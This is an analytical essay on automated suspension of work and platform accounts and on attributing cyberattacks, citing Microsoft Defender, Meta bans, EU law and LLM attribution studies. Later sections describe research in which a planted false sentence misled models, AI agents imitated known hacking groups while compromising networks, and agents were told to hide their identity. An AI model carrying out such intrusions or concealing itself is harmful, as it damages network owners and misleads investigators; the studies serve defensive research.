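| | An employer disables a work account | A platform bans a user |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To shut out an intruder and return the account to its owner | To shut out the owner because of what they posted or did |
| Urgency | Minutes, if the intruder is copying or encrypting files | Minutes for a credible death threat, much longer for most violations |
| Duration | Usually hours, until the owner has a new password | Often permanent |
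| Harm from a mistake | Lost work, and delays for people who depend on it | Lost customers, contacts, photographs and reputation |
| How to object | Telephone the help desk or a manager | Submit an appeal, which software may decide |

When an employer locks the accountant out by mistake, both want her back at work. She can call colleagues who know her, and her employer loses money for every hour she is idle. A platform with billions of users loses almost nothing by banning one of them, so it has much less reason to restore the account quickly. An employer that suspects the accountant herself also has less reason to hurry, because the suspension may be a step towards dismissal.

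Platforms sometimes mistake a hacked account for an abusive one. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) relays a New York Times report on Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened. Meta should have removed the hackers and given her the accounts back.

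### How Microsoft disables an account automatically

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, a feature of its Defender security products, is one of the most developed examples of software that suspends work accounts without waiting for approval. In the first of three stages Microsoft describes, Defender combines signals from computers, logins, email and cloud applications into a single incident. A strange login to an accountant's mailbox might mean little by itself, but it means more if the same session sets up a rule that forwards her mail to an outside address and then tries to reach a file server.

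Defender next identifies the accounts and devices that the attacker controls and is using to spread the attack, then acts on them. If the organisation keeps its accounts on its own servers, Defender disables the accountant's account there, and also in Microsoft's cloud directory if the two are linked. A milder action, "contain user", leaves the account active but stops anyone from using it to reach computers that Defender protects. Microsoft says this is meant to block the attack while preserving normal business communication where possible.

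Attack disruption in Microsoft Defender doesn't need a person's approval. Defender also has a "Semi" automation setting for groups of devices, under which certain repairs wait for a person, but Microsoft notes that attack disruption can still act under that setting. An administrator who chose "Semi" to require human approval would get it for those repairs but not for containment.

An organisation can exempt particular accounts from automated responses in advance. Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions* suggests doing this for sensitive accounts, but the exclusions do not cover responses triggered by the customer's own detection rules. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against exclusions in general, because they weaken the defence against serious attacks. An intruder who took over an excluded administrator's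 account, the kind intruders most want, would not be stopped automatically. To switch the feature off altogether, a customer has to open a support case and explain why.

The suspension lasts until someone reverses it. To do so, an operator opens the incident page, which labels the suspended users and lists every automatic action, and selects "enable user". Microsoft warns operators to finish investigating first, because re-enabling an account too early could let the attacker resume. The warning is reasonable, given one attack that Microsoft describes. About half an hour after their activity began, intruders used a stolen account to try to encrypt computers remotely. Defender had already contained the account, and the computers Defender protected were not encrypted. Later that day, the intruders tried again through other stolen accounts.

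### What 99% precision would mean

Microsoft publishes no count of accounts that attack disruption has disabled by mistake, and there appears to be no independent measurement. The closest figure comes from Microsoft, which says it keeps containment actions at a "confidence level of 99% or higher", based on data from live use. Confidence here means precision, the share of detections that turn out to be real attacks. Microsoft classifies the detections itself, using machine learning and its own experts. It runs new detectors in an audit mode before release and introduces them gradually.

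The figure is impressive if correct, but it counts detections rather than people. An incident can be a real attack and still include an account that the intruder never controlled. The figure also excludes attacks that Defender missed.

A high average precision can hide a group for whom the system works badly. Suppose 10 of 1,000 automatic suspensions are mistakes, giving 99% precision. That passes even the strict test in the case for letting machines act first, which required more than a 71% chance of attack to suspend a hospital clinician. But suppose 20 of those suspensions involve clinicians on night shifts, who log in at odd hours from shared computers, and 8 of the 10 mistakes are among those 20. Precision for these clinicians is only 60%, which fails the test, so the software should wait for a person.

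A hospital deciding whether to exclude clinicians from automatic suspension needs figures for its own staff. Microsoft's advice against exclusions is sound if 99% of clinicians' suspensions really are correct, but following it would hurt patients if only 60% are. The hospital could find out by recording every suspension and its eventual explanation, though a small hospital might wait years for enough cases.

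### The Oversight Board's first account case

Platforms have published more about their mistakes, partly because so many users have complained. On 4 June 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation independently, decided its first case about a banned account. *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, which Meta permanently disabled in 2025.

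Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. A third made an unfounded sexual accusation against her. She complained to Meta employees she knew, and they passed the complaint to internal teams. In the first review, staff removed only the sexual accusation. In the second, they identified the death threats and banned the account. The account had not quite reached the number of violations at which Meta removes accounts automatically, so people made the decision at every stage.

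The Board upheld the ban. It found the threats credible and saw no public interest in leaving them up. Earlier penalties had not changed the user's behaviour. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped the user from broadcasting live. Instagram does not suspend accounts temporarily for breaking its rules, so a user can go from losing live video, which many people never use, to losing the whole account. The Board suggested intermediate penalties, such as making an account read-only for a set period.

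The Board's main criticism was that Meta took too long. Nobody had reviewed either threat promptly, which exposed the journalist to what the Board called "intolerable risk for a prolonged period". A target without contacts at the company would have had no recourse. The Board also considered the delay unfair to the account holder, since earlier penalties might have given him more chances to change. Requiring a person to approve every ban would not have helped the journalist, because she had trouble getting anyone to review the threats in the first place.

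More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Most came from people who said Meta had banned them for reasons they did not understand or thought wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted nothing of the kind. Others said they had lost accounts after strangers broke into them, or had appeals rejected within moments. The Board did not verify these stories, and satisfied users had little reason to write, so the comments show what kinds of failure occur but not how often.

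The Board issued principles for the whole industry instead of formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. It says users should be able to read clear rules, learn why they lost an account and what part automation played, and give written reasons when they appeal. The Board is more selective about human review than many commenters. It wants companies to use better AI in appeals and to prioritize human review in "edge cases", especially where a single violation leads directly to a permanent ban. It also says an appeal is not effective if it runs the same decision through the same automated process.

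### Reports of wrongful bans

In March 2026, Meta announced that AI would take on more moderation and more appeals, and it later laid off thousands of employees, including people who did that work. By June, large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). For some kinds of violation, Meta aimed to automate at least 90% by the end of the year.

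In July, the New York Times reported on people who had lost accounts, including Camille Hanson, who teaches English online from Portugal with her husband. The couple had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta told her that their Facebook and Instagram accounts had broken its rules on fraud and deception and that it had marked them for deletion. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. Constantin reports that more than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals.

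Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper raised. Both points may be true, in which case Hanson's ban is poor evidence against the new system. But Meta did not say how often its staff are wrong, so the error rate could still be high after a 13% reduction. If the figure refers to mistakes per decision, the AI would make more mistakes in total than the staff did once it made about 15% more decisions.

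Human reviewers also make disputed bans. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), published on 2 December, announces a case about an Instagram account that had posted nothing except its profile picture, which showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a twentieth-century Romanian fascist movement. The account's name included a racial slur. Two users reported the account, a human reviewer found that the picture broke the rules on dangerous organisations, and Meta permanently disabled the account in February 2026. The owner did not appeal. The Board will consider when a name or picture is enough to justify a ban. This is a question about the rule, and it would be just as hard if software had applied it.

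### What EU law requires

Two European Union laws give people rights against automated suspensions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. As adopted in 2016, it allows such decisions only if

- they are necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation;
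- EU or national law authorises them and protects the person's rights; or
- the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about credit scores, that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation must comply without waiting for someone to object.

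A permanent ban that closes a family's business very probably counts as a significant effect. An hour without a work account usually would not, though it might for a contractor paid by the hour. Under the GDPR's preamble, a law might authorise automated decisions to keep a service secure and reliable, but an employer would still need such a law or another exception. A platform would probably rely on its contract with the user and have to show that automation was necessary, not just cheaper. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening this test, so that the contract exception could apply even where a person could have made the decision.

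The Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms, deals more directly with bans. Article 17 requires a platform that suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons, including the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, any use of automation and the ways to seek redress. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Article 20(6) requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise decisions on these complaints, which the platform may not make solely by automated means. The smallest platforms are generally exempt from the complaint rules.

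EU law lets a platform ban someone automatically and involve a person only after the user complains. The ban can stay in place while the complaint is pending. Article 20 requires a timely answer but sets no specific deadline.

How far Meta followed these rules in Hanson's case is in dispute. Notebookcheck reports that Meta never told her which post had broken its rules, which would be hard to reconcile with Article 17. Constantin describes the rejection of her appeal as automated, but according to Notebookcheck, Meta says people handle such decisions. A user cannot tell from a standard rejection letter whether a person made the decision.

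The DSA also does little for someone like Rodney in a dispute about hacking. Its duty to give reasons applies when a platform acts against what a user has posted or done. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that Hungary's official dispute body has rejected cases about accounts suspended after a hack because it could find no decision to challenge.

### What makes an intervention meaningful

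In 2018, European data protection authorities adopted guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, under which a token gesture does not count as human intervention. If clicking "confirm" were enough, any organisation could easily satisfy the law. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had been involved, but the court held that it had not shown their part to be much more than symbolic. The Court of Justice's credit-score ruling likewise treated the automated score itself as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A court might regard an employer's suspensions as automated if the employer's analysts almost always follow the AI's verdict.

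Authority and competence are still not enough if the reviewer only looks again at what the software has already seen. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw the AI's verdict upheld 88% of its correct accusations and rejected 46% of its false ones. Suppose people reviewing suspended work accounts did equally well and restored every account they thought safe. Let *q* be the share of suspensions that are correct. Out of 1,000 suspended accounts, the reviewers would restore

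460(1 − *q*) accounts to innocent users and 120*q* accounts to intruders.

The two numbers are equal when *q* is about 79%. If 99% of the suspensions were correct, the reviewers would reinstate about 5 innocent users and about 119 intruders. Judging an account differs from judging an email, and a careful reviewer would restore an account only with good evidence. But the calculation shows how a quick second opinion can make an accurate system worse.

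Review helps much more when it brings in new information. An analyst can call the accountant on a number already in the staff directory and ask whether she is in São Paulo. A platform's reviewer can read a user's explanation that a post was satire or news reporting, and the Oversight Board wants appeal forms to invite such explanations. Reviewers also need enough time to look into what they are told.

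Human review may do little to correct a mistaken suspension, as a case from 2025 illustrates. Slashdot, quoting the BBC, describes a user who spent a month appealing against an Instagram ban. The BBC understood that a human moderator had checked the case in June and concluded that the user had broken a policy. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account, apologised and told him he had done nothing wrong. Instagram banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about his experience.

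Publicity often works better than the official route. MyJoyOnline reports that more than 500 people complained to the BBC in 2025 about bans on Facebook and Instagram, and that Meta frequently reversed the bans the BBC raised with it. The threatened journalist got attention through friends at Meta, and Rodney got it through a newspaper. Meta evidently can find people to re-examine a case, but reaching them depends partly on whom the user knows.

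### How often appeals succeed

Several sources publish reversal rates, but most combine banned accounts with deleted posts and other restrictions.

| Decisions reviewed | Number decided | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to platforms under the DSA, first two years | 165 million | 30% |
| Complaints to very large platforms, second half of 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| Outside review by Appeals Centre Europe, all disputes where it saw the content | about 2,900 | 59% |
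| Outside review by Appeals Centre Europe, account suspensions only | fewer than 150 | 35% |

The first row comes from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). The second comes from *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, in which Maynard added up figures from the platforms' own reports. The others come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre is one of the independent bodies that EU users can take disputes to under Article 21 of the DSA. RTÉ reports that the centre's start-up money came from the trust that funds the Oversight Board, though the centre says it is independent of Meta.

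A platform's reversal rate is an unreliable measure of its error rate. If a platform bans 10,000 accounts, 1,000 owners appeal and the platform reverses 390 of the bans, it has admitted to 390 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, or 3.9%. The true figure could be higher, because some innocent people never appeal and the platform wrongly rejects some appeals. It could also be lower if the platform restores accounts it was right to ban. Differences between companies are equally hard to interpret. Maynard found that TikTok reversed itself in 46% of the complaints it decided and YouTube in under 10%, which could mean that YouTube makes fewer mistakes or that it is less willing to admit them.

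Outside review should help settle this, but the centre rarely sees the evidence. It received more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, of which over 5,000 fell within its remit. For each one, it asks the platform for the last post that led to the suspension. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. Platforms sometimes said they could not find it, and sometimes sent something of little use, such as the user's profile description.

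When a platform sends no evidence within 30 days, the centre can decide for the user by default. It made 7,378 such decisions across all types of dispute. Counting them as reversals would raise its overall reversal rate from 59% to 88%. Maynard reports that 85.5% of all outside decisions in the second half of 2025 went against the platforms, and default decisions probably explain much of that figure. Because default decisions are made when a platform has sent no evidence, they don't show that the bans were wrong. The 35% rate for suspensions avoids this problem, but it comes from a small group of cases in which a platform chose to cooperate or was able to.

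A user who wins may still not get the account back, because these decisions do not bind the platform. Eder and colleagues, some of whom work for the dispute body User Rights, report that nearly 90% of TikTok cases ended in line with its recommendation, compared with around 13% of cases at Meta's platforms. Fewer than 7% of people who complained about Meta got what they wanted. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to reach a decision, by which time a small business may have lost its customers.

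### Suspending first and reviewing soon after

One compromise is to let software suspend an account briefly but require a person to review the case before a longer suspension. Meta has promised something similar. During Brazil's 2026 presidential election, President Lula's campaign accused the company of restricting its accounts unfairly. Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring either side. Wallace reports that Meta described 17 measures to the electoral court, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. Prosecutors told the court that Meta had still not fully complied with its orders.

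Such a rule would clearly have been better for the Hansons. A suspected breach of fraud rules does not require deleting years of work before a person has heard the owner's side. Meta could have stopped the account from advertising or taking payments while someone checked. The compromise could also have helped the threatened journalist. If software had hidden the bullseye posts at once and frozen the account until a person reviewed it, she would have been protected earlier and the user would have had a warning he could not ignore. It is uncertain, though, whether software would have recognised the threats.

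The compromise is much harder to defend in the case of No Kings, a US protest movement. On 17 October 2026, during a national day of action, Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account at about 1:30 pm. The account was invisible for about 90 minutes, and its administrators were locked out for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. A day later it said that its network security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, and that automatic protections had wrongly taken the account down.

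A two-hour deadline would still have allowed that 90-minute outage. During a protest, an election or a product launch, most of the harm from a suspension can happen within two hours, and restoring the account afterwards does not bring the audience back. Faster review would have helped a little, but less than a milder automatic action. If the suspicious activity was a tool reading too many pages, Meta could have slowed or blocked the tool and left the coalition's posts visible. Microsoft's "contain user" action similarly restricts what an account can reach without disabling it.

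If nobody reviews a case in time, a platform can reasonably restore a suspected rule-breaker's account unless someone's safety is threatened. An employer can't safely do the same with a stolen account, so the accountant has to prove her identity and change her password first. She doesn't have to wait for an analyst to finish the investigation, but her employer needs someone on duty day and night to help her.

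Criminals will also try to exploit any quick way back into an account. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to Constantin. Identity checks must therefore be strict enough to stop impostors, and some genuine owners will fail them. Rodney sent identity documents without success.

The largest companies can afford enough staff to review complaints promptly. The 45.3 million complaints in Maynard's figures amount to about 246,000 a day. Reviewing each for five minutes would take about 2,570 eight-hour shifts a day. If a shift costs $200, that is less than $190 million a year, shared among several companies. Spending half an hour on each complaint would cost about $1.1 billion a year. Meta alone had revenue of $201 billion in 2025. Most of these complaints concern matters less serious than a permanent ban, so a platform could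 spend half an hour on each ban and much less on other complaints.

A deadline also needs a consequence if the company misses it. When a platform sends no evidence, Appeals Centre Europe decides in the user's favour by default, but the platform can ignore the decision. A stronger rule would prevent a platform from deleting an account, or making a ban permanent, until a named reviewer had recorded the evidence and answered the user's explanation. Delay would still harm the user, who would remain suspended, but it would not destroy the photographs, contacts and followers that a later appeal might restore.

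## Attributing an attack: what the evidence shows and who decides to name someone

An employer can shut an intruder out of the accountant's mailbox without knowing who the intruder is. Her managers will still want to know, because a criminal after the payroll money would probably act differently next from an intelligence service after the company's contracts. Analysts identify an intruder in steps, and evidence that is good enough for an early step can be far too weak for a later one.

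### From related intrusions to a public accusation

Suppose three other companies each find the same forwarding rule on a payroll employee's mailbox, and the mail stolen from all four went to one rented server. An analyst can group the intrusions into a single campaign without knowing anything about the people behind it, but accusing someone takes three more steps.

| Step | Example | Evidence needed |
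|---|---|---|
| Group related activity | One attacker broke into all four companies | Shared servers, malware or methods, close together in time |
| Link it to a known group | The attacker is the group that researchers call APT28 | Overlaps with the group's earlier attacks that other groups do not share |
| Link the group to a state or organisation | APT28 is a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency | Evidence about people, such as their identities, orders, payments or private messages |
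| Accuse publicly | A government blames Russia | The evidence above, and a decision that an accusation would serve some purpose |

An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled group that pursues its targets over a long period. Analysts link an intrusion to such a group by comparing techniques, reused internet addresses and domain names, and habits such as language and working rhythm, according to *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025). All of these clues can mislead. Criminals rent servers that other criminals have used, and unrelated groups buy the same tools. In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent blamed suspicious traffic at a financial network on the malware QakBot because the technical traces resembled QakBot's, but the traffic came from the servers of another malware family, IcedID.

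A company's logs can show how an intruder works but seldom who pays the intruder or gives the orders, so they rarely support attributing an attack to a state. Governments can also draw on intercepted messages, informants and financial records, which a security operations center and its AI usually don't have access to.

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), the security scholars Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan describe attribution as a way of reducing uncertainty at three levels, rather than a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. Technical analysts work out how the intrusion happened. Others combine those findings with what they know about the victim, the attacker's likely aims and the wider situation. Leaders then judge who is responsible and how to respond. Rid and Buchanan conclude that "attribution is what states make of it". A government can become more certain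 by devoting more time, skill and money to the work, and how much it devotes depends on the political stakes.

### How analysts state confidence

Under US intelligence agencies' analytic standards, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, "very likely" means 80% to 95%, and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. Analysts separately state their confidence as low, moderate or high to describe how good the evidence is. For example, they might think it likely that APT28 carried out an attack but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on one source and a second could easily change it.

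Uncertainty accumulates from step to step. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the four intrusions belong together, 85% sure that, if so, APT28 carried them out, and 90% sure that APT28 works for the GRU. Each judgement counts as "very likely". The probability that all three are right is

0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.69,

which is only "likely". The probability that Russia was responsible could be higher, because the analyst might have confused APT28 with another Russian group and still have the right country. As with alerts, these percentages are useful only if they are calibrated.

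### How often AI names the right group

*AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes a system that searches 2,199 published threat reports for cases similar to an attack, using the attack's techniques, malware names, internet addresses and dates. A language model then names the two most likely groups and explains its choice. In a test on 30 other reports, the best model, GPT-4o, put the right group first in 19 cases (63.33%), choosing from more than 150 known groups. The right group was among its two guesses in 22 cases, and the right country came first in 26.

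National attribution was more accurate partly because groups from the same country resemble each other. In one case the system named APT29 first when the report was about APT28, another Russian group. In another it named Kimsuky instead of Lazarus, which is also North Korean.

With only 30 reports and 19 correct answers, the true accuracy on similar reports could plausibly be from about 46% to 78%. Rani and Shukla ran the model three times per report and counted a success if any of the three answers was right. Accuracy on a single try must therefore be between 21%, if only one of the three answers was right for each success, and 63%, if all three were. An analyst investigating a new intrusion would not know which of three conflicting answers was right.

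The models had probably not seen the answers in training, because Rani and Shukla chose test reports published after the models' training data ended. They also switched off web search. But the test was easier than a real investigation because the evidence came from finished reports, whose writers had already identified the malware and selected the facts that supported their conclusion. One test case listed Crimson RAT, a spying program closely associated with the group APT36. An analyst at the start of an investigation may have only an unfamiliar file and a few internet addresses.

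Newer results vary widely depending on the questions used. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, retested ten models on two sets of attribution questions and marked both by the same strict rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right group in 82% of cases on CTI-Bench but only 42% on AthenaBench. GPT-5.4 scored 70% and 30%. Both models are older than the current generation. CTI-Bench came out a year before AthenaBench, so the models may have been trained on more of its source reports with the attackers' names included, or the AthenaBench questions may be harder.

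The marking rule matters almost as much. On the same 50 CTI-Bench answers, Llama 3.3 scored 44% when only the exact group counted and 70% when a related group counted too. In one answer, it named Transparent Tribe when the correct group was SideCopy. A related group may be close enough for a defender who wants to know what the intruder will do next, but charging the wrong people is a serious mistake for a prosecutor.

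A high score can also come from a short list of candidates. *Threat Actor Attribution Applying a Tactics–Techniques–Procedures Approach* (Hussain and Petrova, 2026) reports 93.19% accuracy for a conventional machine-learning model that used attack techniques and the victim's country and industry. The model chose among only ten groups, and the data contained only attacks by those ten. Given an attack by a new group, a model trained this way will still name one of the ten. Hussain and Petrova also left out incidents that sources had attributed to more than one group, which are the cases where analysts most need help. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-5 linked attacks to the right group 89% of the time when it chose from given candidates, but assigned attacks to the right campaign only 71% of the time.

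### Real names in the wrong context

Models also make mistakes when they read threat reports, before they compare any groups. In *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft analysts supplied examples of the reports they work on and the answers they expected. The models explained how an attack happened better than they described who was behind it. On a five-point scale for factual accuracy, o3-mini averaged 4.6 for causes and 3.7 for attackers, while GPT-4o averaged 3.5 and 1.5. The models were much worse at listing the techniques in a report. None found more than 23% of them, and at best 35% of those they listed were right, so attribution that relies on techniques would start from a very incomplete list.

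Those models are old, and Microsoft's analysts did better with a system that checked details against outside databases and let them correct it. It also found things they had missed. One reviewer had read several articles about attacks on MikroTik routers but learned only from the system that many of the devices came with a built-in administrator account and a blank password.

More recent models still confuse the attacker with other groups named in the same report. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, had models extract groups, vulnerabilities and techniques from 315 threat reports. Qian estimates that only 1.2% of the false positives had no support in the text, while 65.6% were real names that belonged to the background. For instance, if a report said that an attack resembled earlier work by Lazarus, the model might list Lazarus as the attacker. Another 19.9% were relevant to the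 attack but missing from the answer key, so the scores somewhat understate the models' accuracy. The exact percentages are less certain because AI annotators from other companies sorted the errors.

A hurried reviewer can easily miss this kind of error. An analyst who searches the report for "Lazarus" will find the name and may approve the answer. The analyst has to read the surrounding passage to see whether it describes this attack or an older one.

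Qian also added one false sentence to reports, linking the attack to something uninvolved. This changed the models' high-confidence judgements in 95.6% to 100% of 45 test cases. Even a sentence explicitly marked as unrelated misled them in up to 26.7% of cases. Some confidence measures helped to rank answers. Among the group names that one model extracted most consistently, 50% were right, compared with 32% overall. A SOC could use such a ranking to decide what people should check first, but half of the best-ranked names would still be wrong.

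### Evidence planted to mislead

Attackers can plant false evidence too. *A Modular Approach to Automatic Cyber Threat Attribution using Opinion Pools* (2024) defines a false flag as a clue that an attacker leaves to avoid attribution or to blame someone else. The best-known case is Olympic Destroyer, malware that disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, in February 2018. It took down the official website and the Wi-Fi, and some spectators could not print their tickets.

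Security companies soon found similarities to malware from North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups. The most striking was in a hidden record of the tools used to build the file, which exactly matched the record in malware by Lazarus, the North Korean group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then found that the record described older tools than the ones that had produced the code, so someone had evidently copied it from Lazarus to cast suspicion on North Korea. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged officers of the GRU's Unit 74455, also known as Sandworm or APT44, with the attack. Russia denied responsibility.

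Kaspersky's researchers checked whether the exact match was consistent with the rest of the evidence. Software that only measured similarity would have treated the match as the strongest evidence in the file. An AI system can be told to make the same check as the researchers, but Meng and colleagues found that models were unreliable at recognising false flags. GPT-5 achieved an F1 score of 0.68, where 1 is perfect, and most other models scored below 0.6.

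Anyone can plant a false clue in a program by adding a few words of Korean or changing its timestamps. Maintaining a believable set of servers, targets and working hours for years takes much more work, so analysts have often trusted an attacker's behaviour more than the contents of a file.

### AI agents that imitate known groups

AI could make behaviour easy to imitate as well. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, June 2026) reported 20 simulated attacks by AI agents, each imitating one of five groups. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops agents of this kind. Ten attacks targeted an office network, and each took over at least two machines. The other ten targeted a better-divided military network, and AI defenders or the network's barriers stopped nearly all of them early.

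The researchers compared the techniques in the office attacks with each group's profile in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

| Group imitated | Techniques observed | Also in the group's profile |
|---|---|---|
| APT29 (Russia) | 41 | 33 (80%) |
| APT28 (Russia) | 45 | 32 (71%) |
| APT41 (China) | 42 | 27 (64%) |
| APT44 (Russia) | 42 | 25 (60%) |
| Lazarus (North Korea) | 38 | 21 (55%) |

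Balassone and colleagues conclude that the imitations were good enough for someone to mistake them for the real groups, but the percentages alone do not establish this. Many groups share techniques, so an attack that imitated APT28 might match the Lazarus profile almost as well, and the researchers did not test whether the attacks would fool analysts. The agents also left out much of what makes these groups recognisable, including custom malware and any effort to destroy evidence. No attack used more than about a third of the relevant techniques in the group's profile.

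The agents resembled one another more clearly than they resembled the real groups. All five began by scanning the network and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten office attacks, they took over the same piece of the defenders' security software and used it to control other machines, although no group's profile includes this. Differences between the groups appeared only later, if the agents got far enough into the network. All the attacks used one model, Claude Opus 4.6, so other models might behave differently.

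Both imitation and similarity weaken attribution by behaviour alone. Let *π* be the probability that a group is responsible, judged from other evidence. Let *a* be the share of the group's attacks that show a certain pattern, and *b* the share of everyone else's attacks that do. Once an analyst sees the pattern, the probability becomes

*πa* / (*πa* + (1 − *π*)*b*).

Suppose *π* is 30% and *a* is 80%. If *b*, the share of other attacks that show the pattern, is only 5%, the probability rises to 87%. If AI agents spread the pattern and *b* reaches 40%, the probability rises only to 46%. If *b* reaches 80%, the pattern provides no evidence and the probability stays at 30%. Analysts would then have to depend more on malware code, payments and human sources.

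Defenders can sometimes identify which AI model is behind an attack. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoy services that offer passwords only to visitors who first write something, such as a short record of a change to the system. Models write these records differently, and some reveal their own names when prompted. The method picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. When the researchers told agents to hide their identity, the names became unreliable, but the writing still gave useful clues.

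Knowing which AI model was used in an attack may help an analyst group related attacks, especially if the software around the model is unusual. It does very little to identify the attacker, since a criminal in one country and an intelligence officer in another can run the same model. A headline about an attack by "a Chinese AI" could easily mislead readers into blaming China.

### Why an accusation is a policy choice

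Even a government that is certain who attacked it has to decide whether to say so. An accusation can warn other victims, win support from allies and help justify sanctions. It can also reveal how the government found out, and the government might then lose an informant or access to an intercepted channel. If no penalty follows, other attackers may conclude they have little to fear.

The Olympic Destroyer case shows that officials can attribute an attack long before anyone is charged. Within weeks of the attack, anonymous US officials told the Washington Post that Russian military spies had carried it out and tried to blame North Korea. Criminal charges came more than two and a half years later. Politics may not explain the whole delay, because prosecutors need evidence they can show in court.

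In October 2018, Britain openly separated the security assessment from the government's judgement when it accused the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, of several attacks. Its National Cyber Security Centre assessed with high confidence that the GRU was almost certainly responsible. The government then cited that assessment and the broader context when it judged that the Russian state was responsible.

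An accusation can also have legal effects. International law holds a state responsible for its own agencies and for private groups that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. These grounds don't cover a criminal gang that a government merely leaves alone, so accusing "hackers in Russia" is different from accusing "the Russian state". A wronged state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, but only against the state responsible. A state that retaliates because of a mistaken attribution therefore breaks the law itself. Balassone and colleagues warn that such mistakes would be easier to provoke if imitating another attacker took little effort.

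The European Union's rules on cyber sanctions, adopted in 2019, let it punish particular people and organisations without formally holding their state responsible. An official accusation against a state could also affect whether a victim's insurer pays, because Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has since 2023 required many cyber policies to exclude losses from some state-backed attacks.

A government that is 90% sure who carried out an attack might reasonably warn an ally in private, wait for better evidence before speaking publicly, and refuse to retaliate at all. The probability alone doesn't determine any of these choices. AI can estimate it and set out the consequences of each choice, but ministers answer to voters and other governments for the decision. In a company, the executives and their lawyers should decide, and most companies have little to gain from accusing a foreign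 state themselves.

### Human analysts make mistakes too

One reply is that people are hardly a safe alternative. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into US military computers. Officials suspected Iraq because of the political situation, but investigators eventually traced the intrusions to three teenagers, two in California and one in Israel. A cautious AI system that used only the technical evidence might have left the source listed as unknown.

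Human attribution does need checking, but current tests can't show that AI does it better. Most of them use published human attributions as the correct answers, so they measure agreement with human analysts. If a report blamed the wrong group, a model that named the right one would be marked wrong. A fairer test would use old cases in which a confession, a leak or a trial later settled the question, and give analysts and models only the evidence available in the first week. Olympic Destroyer would be a good candidate, but every current model's training data includes the outcome.

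Politics also affects AI attribution, because AI learns from public accusations. Hussain and Petrova took their incidents from a European database that favours politically important cases and larger European countries, and they warn that it may omit significant espionage. Its attributions come from sources including security companies' reports, court cases, politicians' statements and attackers' own claims. A model trained on such data learns which groups people have accused, and that depends partly on whom companies and governments choose to investigate and name.

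Human error is a good reason to use AI to test an analyst's conclusion, for example by listing the other groups that fit the evidence and the facts that would rule each one out. But it does little to justify letting software publish an accusation, because whether to name an attacker would still be a policy choice even if the software were right more often than an intelligence agency.

### Using a provisional answer for defence

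A SOC can use an attribution that is still too uncertain to defend in public. Hussain and Petrova argue that even a probable answer helps an organisation work out which threats matter most. If the accountant's intruder resembles a group that usually steals backups next, an analyst can check the backup server that afternoon. If the guess is wrong, the analyst loses an hour or two, and nobody outside the company is harmed.

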